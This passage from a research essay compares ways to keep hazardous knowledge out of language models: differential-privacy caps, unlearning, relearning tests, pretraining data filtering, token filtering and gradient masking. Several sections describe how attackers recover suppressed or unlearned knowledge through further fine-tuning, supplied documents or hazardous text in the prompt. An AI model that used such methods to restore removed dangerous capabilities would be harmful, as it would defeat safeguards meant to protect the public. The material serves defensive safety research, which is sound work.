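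Current models fit this trend. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 facts in seven levels of obscurity, excluding any that a model could work out by rule. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Newer models of the same size did not score detectably better.

GPT-5.5 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly on the second-hardest level. On the hardest level, the best models reached 22 to 28 percent, partly through lucky guesses. Li assigned questions to levels largely according to which models could answer them, so the levels can't be converted into document counts. Still, the hardest level included computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name their field and a piece of their work.

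A model may also have stored a fact that it fails to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its test but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answered directly. When the models reasoned before answering, failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. Tests of direct recall can therefore put the lower limit too high. Li found that reasoning helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with those at the hardest level, presumably because the models hadn't stored them.

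The upper limit may behave differently, because with DP-SGD it depends mainly on the noise and on how often training draws each sequence. If it stayed the same while the lower limit fell, the window would widen, and a cap would matter more for large models than for small ones. But larger models may treat independent accounts of a hazard more like copies, as Kazdan and colleagues' results on translations suggest. If so, fewer accounts would be enough to overcome the cap.

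Repeated passes over the data also reduce the number of documents a model needs to learn a fact in ordinary training, since four passes turn 30 documents into 120 exposures. They don't change the fact's share of the data, which may be why longer training did so little below the threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Repeating only selected text raises its share. O'Brien and colleagues gave extra weight to specialized material in the last 50 billion tokens of training, so any hazardous knowledge in that material would also be seen more often.

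Under a cap, the effect of more passes depends on whether the developer holds the noise or ε constant. By the VaultGemma estimate, four times as many steps with the same noise would halve the upper limit. Keeping ε fixed would take about twice the noise, which would restore the original limit.

### Can a model work out what it has not read?

None of these thresholds applies to a detail that a model can infer from common knowledge, because the model doesn't need to learn it from text that states it.

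Models can make some inferences of this kind. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and could then infer which chatbot had produced certain sample responses in its training data. It could not do this for every kind of behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. In the experiment with retold scientific documents described earlier, models also improved on questions whose answers the source documents only implied.

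Studies that trace facts to training data also find influential examples that never state the fact in question, according to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026). These examples teach the model what the subject is associated with, or what kind of answer usually fits that kind of question. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly reports that the internal representations of models trained on biological data could still contain useful signals about hazardous material that developers had filtered out. These models are not chatbots, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

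Combining facts is still harder than recalling them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes a series of studies in which models could recall two facts separately but failed questions that required both. A model might correctly answer who invented a glaze and where that potter was born, but not where the glaze's inventor was born. Sometimes the model had retrieved the potter's name internally, but its later layers didn't use it.

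This limits what a model can infer in a single step, but it is less reassuring for models that reason in writing. Such a model can write down the potter's name and then recall where that person was born, so it needs only one fact at a time. The gains in recall from reasoning make this more plausible, although recalling a fact is much easier than deriving a new technical result.

How much a model can infer depends on the detail. Li gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. General knowledge may narrow it to about 500 possible years, but the remaining nine bits of information have to come from a source. A cap could protect a detail like that. Many technical details are less arbitrary. If general knowledge of ceramics narrowed the safe temperature for Tarn blue, the invented glaze from earlier, to eight possible settings, a potter could test all eight. A model that had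 never read the guide could then still give the potter enough information to find the right temperature.

A direct test would be to remove one harmless technical detail from a large model's pretraining data, keep the rest of the subject, and check whether the model can derive the missing detail. No published experiment seems to have done this with a current model.

### Looking the detail up

A model with a search tool may be able to look up the detail instead of remembering or inferring it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave their filtered models the relevant abstract with each question. The models answered well despite their lack of background knowledge. A capped model would probably do the same, because the cap limits what the model learns from each training example and doesn't affect its use of text it reads while answering.

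Rarity offers much less protection when a model can search. A model may need a hundred documents to learn a fact in training, but only one to find it by searching. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the document too, so the model would add little. This is less convincing when the document is in a language the person can't read or is too technical for them to recognize as useful. The cap is therefore most useful for details that a model can't work out from general knowledge or find by searching, perhaps because the page has disappeared from the web since the developer collected the training data.

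## What does unlearning show about rare and common knowledge?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Current methods remove rare knowledge more easily than common knowledge, and a cap on per-example influence is also weakest against common knowledge. Unlearning methods also tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. A cap might do better here because it acts during training.

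The surest way to make a model unlearn something is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this can cost millions for a large model. Most methods instead adjust the trained model, using a forget set of material it should lose and usually a retain set of material it should keep.

### When there is nothing to unlearn

If a model would be nearly the same without a certain example, it has nothing to unlearn about that example. Differential privacy guarantees this in advance for every example. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, defined unlearning in similar terms. Let $M_1$ be a model that trained on all the data and then unlearned the forget set, possibly with the help of some statistics saved from training. Let $M_0$ be a model that trained without the forget set and then went through the same unlearning procedure with nothing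 to delete. For every set $Q$ of possible models, they require

$$P[M_1 \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M_0 \in Q] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. An observer then can't easily distinguish the two models.

If a model is trained with differential privacy and the forget set is a single example, the unlearning procedure can return the model unchanged. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) calls this an "unlearning bonus". The developer has already accepted lower accuracy by training the model privately.

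Group privacy makes the guarantee weaker for larger forget sets, so a developer who wants to unlearn many examples this way has to train with more noise. The deletion capacity of a method is the largest number of examples it can unlearn, even if someone picks the worst possible ones, before its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by more than a set amount $\alpha$. For differential privacy, Huang and Canonne showed that the capacity is, up to a constant factor,

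$$m \approx \frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)}}$$

for $n$ examples and $d$ parameters. Here $\varepsilon$ covers the whole forget set and not just one example. Sekhari and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly looser version with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.01.

With a million examples, 10,000 parameters, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives about 27 examples. With a million parameters, it gives about three. For a model with VaultGemma's size, data and $\delta$, it gives about 840 sequences, or one in 15 million. The developer would have to train that model with far more noise than Google used. These figures only indicate the scale, because the formula omits a constant and assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

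A method can unlearn more if it uses the forget set. Sekhari and colleagues save the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves around the final parameters. When a deletion request arrives, they use it to estimate where training would have ended without the deleted examples, move the parameters there and add a little noise to hide the remaining error. For $m$ deletions from $n$ training examples, that error scales with $(m/n)^2$, whereas a method that ignores the request has to hide a shift of about $m/n$. If the request covers one example in a thousand, the error scales with a millionth and the shift with a thousandth.

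The capacity then falls as $d^{-1/4}$ instead of $d^{-1/2}$, so a hundred times more parameters reduce it about threefold instead of tenfold. But the table has $d^2$ entries, or $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion parameters, and someone still has to specify which examples to delete.

Without saved statistics, precise deletion can be impossible. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that separates low numbers from high ones and keeps only the smallest high number as its threshold. If that number is deleted, the threshold should move to the second-smallest high number, but the learner has not stored it. To handle any request for up to $m$ deletions, the learner would have to store roughly $m$ times as much information about its data. Training that discards details of individual examples can therefore make later deletion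 harder, unless no single example had much influence.

These results are all measured in examples, but one fact may be spread over many of them. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) mentions a celebrity's leaked home address, which could appear in thousands of posts. One popular method splits the data into parts, trains a small model on each and retrains only the models affected by a deletion. With 20 parts, about 150 scattered examples are enough to affect every model, and the method then saves nothing over full retraining.

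### Ten times as many biographies

Researchers usually remove a fact from a language model by training the model against answers that state the fact, without tracing which documents the model learned it from. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether this works equally well for rare and common facts.

They began with 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. The biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wordings. After training, the models answered about 80 percent of the questions they had not seen, with little difference between people whose biographies were common and those whose biographies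 were rare. Any later difference was therefore not simply due to the models knowing one group better at the start.

The researchers then tried to remove one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, by training on questions about it. They compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the right answer less likely.
- SimNPO also pushes down the right answer, using a formula adapted from methods that train models on people's preferences.
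- Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

Each method also trained the model on a retain set to limit the damage. The model was then tested with questions and by giving it the beginning of a biography to continue with the missing fact.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on questions about employers to below 20 percent for both common and rare biographies. On biography completion, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the common biographies than for the rare ones. SimNPO produced a similar pattern. Larger models lost the ability to answer questions but kept more of their ability to complete biographies.

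Refusal training was the exception, since completion accuracy never fell below 98 percent for either group. The models had learned to refuse but kept the facts. This matters for hazardous knowledge because someone who gets a refusal could type the opening of a technical document instead. However, the unlearning used only questions, so completion also tested whether its effect carried over to another format.

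### Capitals and book authors

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer occurred within 200 tokens of each other.

| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Assorted Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 |
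| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

Rare facts were again easier to remove for the same loss of general ability. Accuracy on reworded questions fell less for common facts. Where it fell, the model's score on a test of whether proposed answers were true still stayed above 99 percent.

Even the "rare" facts in this experiment were fairly common. The median book-author pair appeared together 124 times, slightly above the threshold of 108 documents that best separated the facts OLMo-7B recalled from the ones it didn't. The experiment therefore compares common knowledge with very common knowledge, and a hazardous detail that appears in five papers is outside its range. The invented biographies are better evidence that frequency itself matters, because real places such as Paris and Oranjestad differ in more than how often people write about them.

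As a side effect, unlearning made the models worse at answering ordinary questions in their own words, but it hardly changed their scores on two tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers. A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores such as WMDP could miss both knowledge that survived unlearning and damage to useful knowledge.

Common facts may be harder to remove partly because they appear in so many forms in the training data. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes removing one simple fact from a small model in English. The effect was about half as strong in languages with similar words and quite weak in Russian and Portuguese. A fact that is common in several languages might need unlearning in each of them.

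### Why memorized images are harder to unlearn

Image classifiers seem to show the opposite pattern. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) used Feldman's memorization score, which measures how much training on an image changes the model's chance of labelling it correctly. For each of two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built three forget sets of 3,000 images: one with the lowest scores, one with the highest, and one with scores near 0.5. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set.

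For most methods, the highly memorized images were the hardest to unlearn. The least memorized images hardly needed unlearning, since the original model already behaved much like one retrained without them. Two methods that train the model on wrong labels did better on the highly memorized images but badly on the least memorized ones, because they pushed accuracy below that of the retrained model, which could still predict the correct labels from similar images.

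Zhao and colleagues used this to improve unlearning. On a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set, they left the least memorized third alone and used different methods for the other two thirds. This approach scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means the same accuracy as the retrained model, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set at once.

They also found that unlearning was harder when a model represented the forget set and the retain set in similar ways. Dual-use biology would probably have this problem, because much of it overlaps with ordinary medicine.

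### How both results can be true

For a fact that many documents state, memorization tends to fall as frequency rises. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing a fact it has never read.

| Chance of a right answer | Fact in 1 document | Fact in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 90% | 99% |
| Retrained without one document that states the fact | 5% | 99% |
| Retrained without any document that states it | 5% | 5% |

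When only one document teaches a fact, the model memorizes that document heavily, so removing its influence requires changing the model a great deal. If 10,000 documents teach the same fact, removing the influence of one of them changes nothing. To remove the fact, an unlearning method has to undo what all 10,000 taught together.

The two experiments also define success differently. Zhao and colleagues want the model to match a retrained one, even if the retrained model still gets the answer right, while Krishnan and colleagues want the model to no longer produce the answer. For barely memorized images, several methods left accuracy on the forget set very high, which is the right result under the first definition but a failure under the second.

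A cap on influence makes unlearning easy only in the first sense. It keeps every example's memorization score low, so deleting one example takes little or no work. The model can still learn a hazardous fact well if it appears in thousands of documents, and Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that such a fact would be hard to remove afterwards by unlearning. Combining the two methods therefore wouldn't fix the main weakness in the defence.

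### Removed, or only hidden?

A model can stop giving an answer that is still stored in its parameters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict standard for removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning removes the date, the parameters after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases.

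One test splits the facts that unlearning was meant to remove into two groups, chosen so that learning one group doesn't help the model infer the other. An attacker retrains the model on one group, and the researchers then test it on the other. If the model answers correctly, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the parameters.

For facts that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after each of three unlearning methods. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of that. With four options and an original accuracy of 80 percent, though, guessing alone would recover only 31 percent.

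The results were different for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. A model that had never learned the birthdays got at most 31.2 percent right after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. Many experiments on influence limits also used fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over fully to pretraining either.

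Later work mostly confirms the finding. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods on a smaller model. Retraining on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set substantially restored knowledge of the rest, and even retraining on harmless data brought knowledge back in most of the unlearned models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it when the attacker tried enough different rates. That attacker trained on other questions from WMDP-Bio, which may have retaught the model some of the subject.

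Newer methods are designed to make relearning difficult. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that lowering the probability of an answer changes the model's present behaviour but doesn't control what the model can learn from further training.

The largest reported gain comes from using gradient ascent during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for a step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps. The resulting billion-parameter model had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without the documents or gradient ascent needed 0.10 million, and applying a standard unlearning method to it after training raised this only to 0.15 million. The advantage of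 gradient ascent over removal alone grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at a billion.

This result weakens the older conclusion that suppressing knowledge can't provide much resistance. However, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and the method needs a forget set. The result also shows that a model can lack knowledge and still acquire it quickly. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical text in general, which is a different task from recovering one obscure fact.

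### Would a capped model resist relearning?

Suppose a detail appears in only one training sequence, and an attacker has other facts on the subject but not that detail. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, retraining it on those other facts can't do much to recover the detail, because the guarantee covers anything someone later does to the model without using the protected sequence. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, any such attack succeeds at most about seven times as often as it would on a model trained without that sequence.

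None of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested offers a guarantee like this, and neither does clipping without noise. With clipping alone, a repeated detail might therefore leave a trace that retraining could strengthen. Such a guarantee is most useful for details that are hard to guess.

The cap gives no reason to expect resistance to an attacker who has the missing document, because the attacker can train without the cap, as Noor and colleagues did with VaultGemma.

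The effect on details that appear in several dozen sequences is harder to predict. Together, those sequences may make the right answer slightly more likely, but not likely enough for the model to produce it. Ramesh and colleagues found a broader effect of this kind in privately fine-tuned versions of GPT-J. These models' predictions differed from the original model's more on the new Wikipedia articles than on older ones, even though the models had gained little factual accuracy. They had learned something from the new articles, but nobody knows whether a little more training on related text would turn such partial learning into correct answers.

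No published study seems to have tested whether a model trained under an influence limit resists relearning. The comparison in *DETER* didn't include clipping or differential privacy, and the VaultGemma experiment involved training the model on new secrets instead of trying to recover old ones.

To test this, researchers could plant harmless, unrelated facts in a pretraining run with DP-SGD, some in one sequence and others in dozens or hundreds. They would then retrain the model on half of the facts and test it on the rest. They would do the same with a second model, pretrained with the same clipping and noise but without the planted facts. If both models did equally well on the test, the limit on per-example influence had kept the facts out of the first model. If the first model did better, it had learned some of them in pretraining.

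## How do these limits compare with methods aimed at dangerous text?

When a developer can recognize dangerous text, methods aimed at that text suppress the hazard better than a uniform limit on every example, and they reduce general ability much less. A uniform limit does better against rare hazards that the developer has overlooked. It may be most useful as a second defence behind a filter, but no one seems to have published an experiment testing that combination on hazardous knowledge.

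### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions from which a filter had deleted documents on dual-use biology. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and its classifier used 0.83 percent as much compute as the training.

The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though less than with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text.

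To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers trained the models on biology papers that accompany WMDP, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with circuit breaking alone. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged.

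A model trained with limits on per-example influence would probably be easier to attack than one trained on filtered data. It would keep the common background knowledge that the filter removes, so an attacker would only have to supply the rare details.

Filtered models could still use hazardous text in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attacker who combined further training with such text in the prompt defeated every version.

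*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Tests of harmless knowledge showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so filtering had little room to lower its score.

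A classifier that does well on a synthetic test may not filter real training data well. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a large model with written instructions was best at separating harmful from harmless synthetic documents. But when they added a classifier of this kind as a second check on what a first classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones.

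### Deleting single tokens

A useful document can contain a few dangerous words, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Researchers tried two ways of handling flagged text, loss masking and removal. If the temperature is flagged in "Tarn blue turns green above 1,140 degrees", loss masking means the model can read the number but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also hides the number from the model by replacing it with a placeholder.

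The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, the neighbouring subject. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. The 7,000-fold gap therefore doesn't mean that each medical fact became 7,000 times harder to learn.

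Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, but they depended heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much weaker. Flagging more text made up for a poor classifier but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Rathi and Radford also worry that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses.

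In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme failure by leaving half of the training data unlabelled. They treated the unlabelled text as safe, as a filter would. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that was 85 percent of the way through its training.

### Steering text into removable parameters

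Selective gradient masking tolerates missing labels better. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of every main layer of the network for the dangerous subject and train on three kinds of text:

- Text labelled dangerous can change only the reserved parameters, because the method sets the gradients of the shared ones to zero.
- Text labelled safe trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
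- Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled dangerous text. This works because once the reserved parameters specialize in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters rather than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the sizes of the gradients.

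The first experiment was to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens with no masking. It ended up about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many. This percentage, the leaked share, shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

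The researchers then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than a strict filter that also deleted text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. The penalty was equivalent to losing about 5 or 6 percent of training compute. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost performance after either gradient masking or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

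Roland and colleagues used a related method with a separate removable module for each subject. With half of the labels missing, performance on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. With filtering, it matched that of an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. The developer can also switch modules on for trusted users, such as virologists, without training a second model.

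These methods still need labels for a good part of the subject. Unlabelled Spanish ends up in the reserved parameters because it resembles labelled Spanish, but no parameters are reserved for a hazard from a subject that nobody labelled. Biology also made up nearly 4 percent of the Wikipedia data, probably far more than a real hazard would.

### Common, rare and unforeseen hazards

The table compares these methods with DP-SGD applied to every example. It assumes that the model can't work out the hazard from other knowledge.

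| | Uniform limit | Filtering | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability lost | Large so far | Little, mostly in neighbouring subjects | Little |
| Extra compute | Slower steps and much more training for the same ability | Under 1 percent for O'Brien and colleagues' filter | About 5 to 6 percent for the same ability |
| Labels | None | For nearly all the dangerous text | For a good part of it |
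| Common hazard | Learned | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Rare hazard in a known subject | Suppressed | Removed if flagged | Mostly removed, even if some text is unlabelled |
| Rare hazard nobody foresaw | Suppressed | Left in the data | Probably left in the shared parameters |

The comparison of general ability is not like for like. The estimate for the uniform limit comes mainly from VaultGemma, which lost a lot of ability under a strict guarantee, and a looser limit would reduce ability less. Nobody seems to have trained a capped model and a filtered one on the same data and given both the same hazard questions. Still, the gap in ability is so wide that a fairer test probably wouldn't reverse it.

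Filtering can work on a hazard that appears in many documents because it depends on whether a classifier recognizes the text, not on how many documents contain it. If twenty people explain a procedure in their own words, a good classifier can flag all twenty explanations. But it also flags harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44 percent when it catches 98 percent of the hazardous text, which means more than half of what it flags is harmless.

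A uniform limit is most attractive for hazards that nobody foresaw. Suppose an obscure result in materials science turns out, years after training, to be useful for building a weapon. No keyword list would have included it, but the limit would have kept the model from learning it if only a few documents stated it. The limit would also have suppressed thousands of obscure results that never became dangerous.

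### Limits aimed at particular text

A developer can also apply a stricter limit to selected text and train more normally on the rest. *Have it your way* (2023) describes a general way to do this with DP-SGD, by sampling some people's data less often than others'. Someone who wants stronger protection gets a smaller ε, and their data appears in fewer batches.

Ganesh and colleagues set the limit for each secret instead. Their method, secret protection, starts with two probabilities. One is $p$, the highest chance that an attacker could guess the secret without the model, and the other is $r$, the highest chance the developer will accept once the attacker has the model. They prove that the attacker can't do better than $r$ if the trained models for any two possible values of the secret differ, in a standard statistical measure called KL divergence, by at most

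$$r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

If a firing temperature has a thousand equally likely values, $p$ is 0.001. The allowed difference is then about 0.37 if the developer accepts $r = 0.1$, and 6.9 at $r = 1$, which is no protection.

The sampling weights described earlier then enforce the limit. If a temperature appears in 40 files and its limit is equivalent to four files, those 40 files get an average weight of a tenth. A file with two secrets counts towards both limits. Applying one limit to all the accounts of a secret solves the problem of many documents that agree. But the guarantee for a secret fails if the developer's list is incomplete, because the omitted files get no reduction.

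Token-weighted differential privacy needs labels inside each example. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, use software that recognizes names, dates and grammatical roles to mark private tokens. People and a language model check samples of the labels. The method splits each example's gradient into a part from sensitive tokens and a part from the others, then shrinks the second part:

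$$g(w) = g_{\text{sens}} + w\,g_{\text{non}}$$

It then clips the result and adds noise as usual. The weight $w$ is typically about 0.2, chosen so that the sensitive tokens make up roughly half of the gradient. Yu and colleagues run this for a few epochs after an initial round of fine-tuning and report protection comparable to standard private fine-tuning in about a tenth of the training time.

They say that the noise mainly damages the parameters that store sensitive content, but their algorithm adds equal noise to every parameter. The weighting gives sensitive tokens a larger share of each update. Any guarantee for this last stage can't cover what the model learned from the same text in earlier, ordinary training. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would want to do the opposite and give flagged tokens less weight. Setting that weight to zero gives Rathi and Radford's loss masking.

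A detector of names and grammatical roles would be little use for finding hazardous text, because whether a detail such as a temperature is dangerous depends on what it is used for.

### Aiming at surprising text

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, aim at text that a public reference model finds improbable, without hand-labelling the training data. The method scores short windows of tokens $W$ by their average surprise,

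$$L = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W}\log p(t_j \mid \text{earlier text})$$

and switches off the training signal for windows above a threshold. The model can still read the masked tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on code that contained 100 invented private values, such as account numbers, each appearing in 100 conversations. They gave an attacker roughly the first three-quarters of each value and 128 attempts to guess the rest. The attacker recovered 66.3 percent of the values after ordinary training and 2.3 percent after the strongest masking, while the model still learned the intended coding tasks.

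This is a better result for repeated secrets than a per-example cap can guarantee. A reference model that was not trained on a value tends to assign a low probability to every copy, so the method can mask all hundred. The method could also mask hazards that nobody foresaw.

Tyagi and colleagues designed the method for private content, though, and the reference model may already have learned hazardous information that is on the public web. A developer could train a reference model on a vetted collection, such as school textbooks, but that model would assign low probability to most specialist science. The method would also mask harmless rare facts, and the coding tests couldn't detect their loss. Choosing the threshold also requires some labelled examples.

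### What a filter leaves behind

Combining defences has helped in some other cases. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks better than either alone. However, adding false biology documents to their filtered models' training data gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' hazard scores. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, undoing the combination of filtering and gradient ascent took about nine times as much medical text as undoing token filtering alone.

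A cap can complement a filter because the filter reduces the number of dangerous documents, and a cap works best when few remain. Suppose 300 sequences contain the one-in-a-million detail from the earlier group-privacy example. If a filter catches 98 percent of them, six remain. At ε = 2, the guarantee sets no useful limit for 300 sequences, but for six it limits the chance of learning the detail to about 16 percent.

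Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, worked out this theory for private text. Their method removes repeated sentences, hides the secrets that a detector finds, and trains with DP-SGD on any text that a second, more cautious detector can't clear. The rest gets ordinary training. If the first detector misses a share $\gamma$ of secrets and the cautious one catches all of those, the effective guarantee for a randomly chosen secret is

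$$\varepsilon' = \ln\big(1 + \gamma(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, this gives about 0.12. This figure averages over secrets the detector finds and secrets it misses, so a missed secret still has only the protection of $\varepsilon = 2$. In tests on two collections of dialogue, models trained this way predicted text almost as well as ordinary models while protecting the secrets.

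*Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model on redacted text and then on the original text with differential privacy. If the detector used to find secrets is imperfect, the method also adds a little noise in the first stage, based on an estimated miss rate, to protect any missed secrets. Only the first stage suits hazardous knowledge, because the second would give the model another chance to learn the removed text. Shi and colleagues warn that the resulting ε is only an estimate, since missed secrets may not be spread evenly across batches.

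These are the closest precedents, but both concern private details in relatively small datasets. For hazards, the benefit of adding a cap to a filter depends on how many documents the filter misses and how many a model needs to learn the hazard. In the earlier illustration, an ordinary model learned a fact after 100 exposures and a capped one after 5,000. If a filter misses 2 percent of documents, the cap matters only for hazards that began with 5,000 to 250,000 documents. Below 5,000, the filter alone leaves too few for the model to learn from. If a larger model needs only seven exposures, the lower bound falls to 350 documents, so a cap behind a filter probably matters most for the largest models.

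This assumes that the filter misses documents at random, but it may miss every account in an unfamiliar language or style. If 200 accounts of a hazard are in a language the classifier wasn't trained on, all 200 may remain, and only the cap would limit what the model learns from them.

Capping only the uncertain documents would spare most of the training data, but each capped step would need more noise. By the scaling rule given earlier, a developer who capped a twentieth of the data and kept ε, the batch size and the number of passes the same would need about 4.5 times as much noise per capped step. There would be far fewer such steps, and ordinary training between them might undo some of the damage from the noise, but nobody has tested this in pretraining.

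A suitable experiment would use invented facts about pottery glazes, each stated in between 1 and 10,000 documents with varied wording. Researchers would pretrain five models on the same data:

1. One with no defence.
2. One with a filter.
3. One with a per-example cap on everything.
4. One with a filter and a cap on everything that remains.
5. One with a filter and a cap on the uncertain documents only.

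In one set of runs, the filter would miss 2 percent of the glaze documents at random. In another, it would miss every document in a certain style. The data would also include invented facts about weaving, with the same numbers of copies as the glaze facts, which the filter would leave alone. The researchers would use the weaving facts to measure how much harmless rare knowledge the cap removes. They would ask about both subjects in new wordings, sample many answers to each question, and then test how easily each model relearns the glaze facts.

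They would also need a model with the filter but no cap, given less training so that its general ability matches that of the models with both defences. If this weaker model retained just as few glaze facts, the cap would have achieved no more than reducing training does. The combination would be worthwhile if it removed glaze facts that the weaker model retained, and kept most of the weaving facts.
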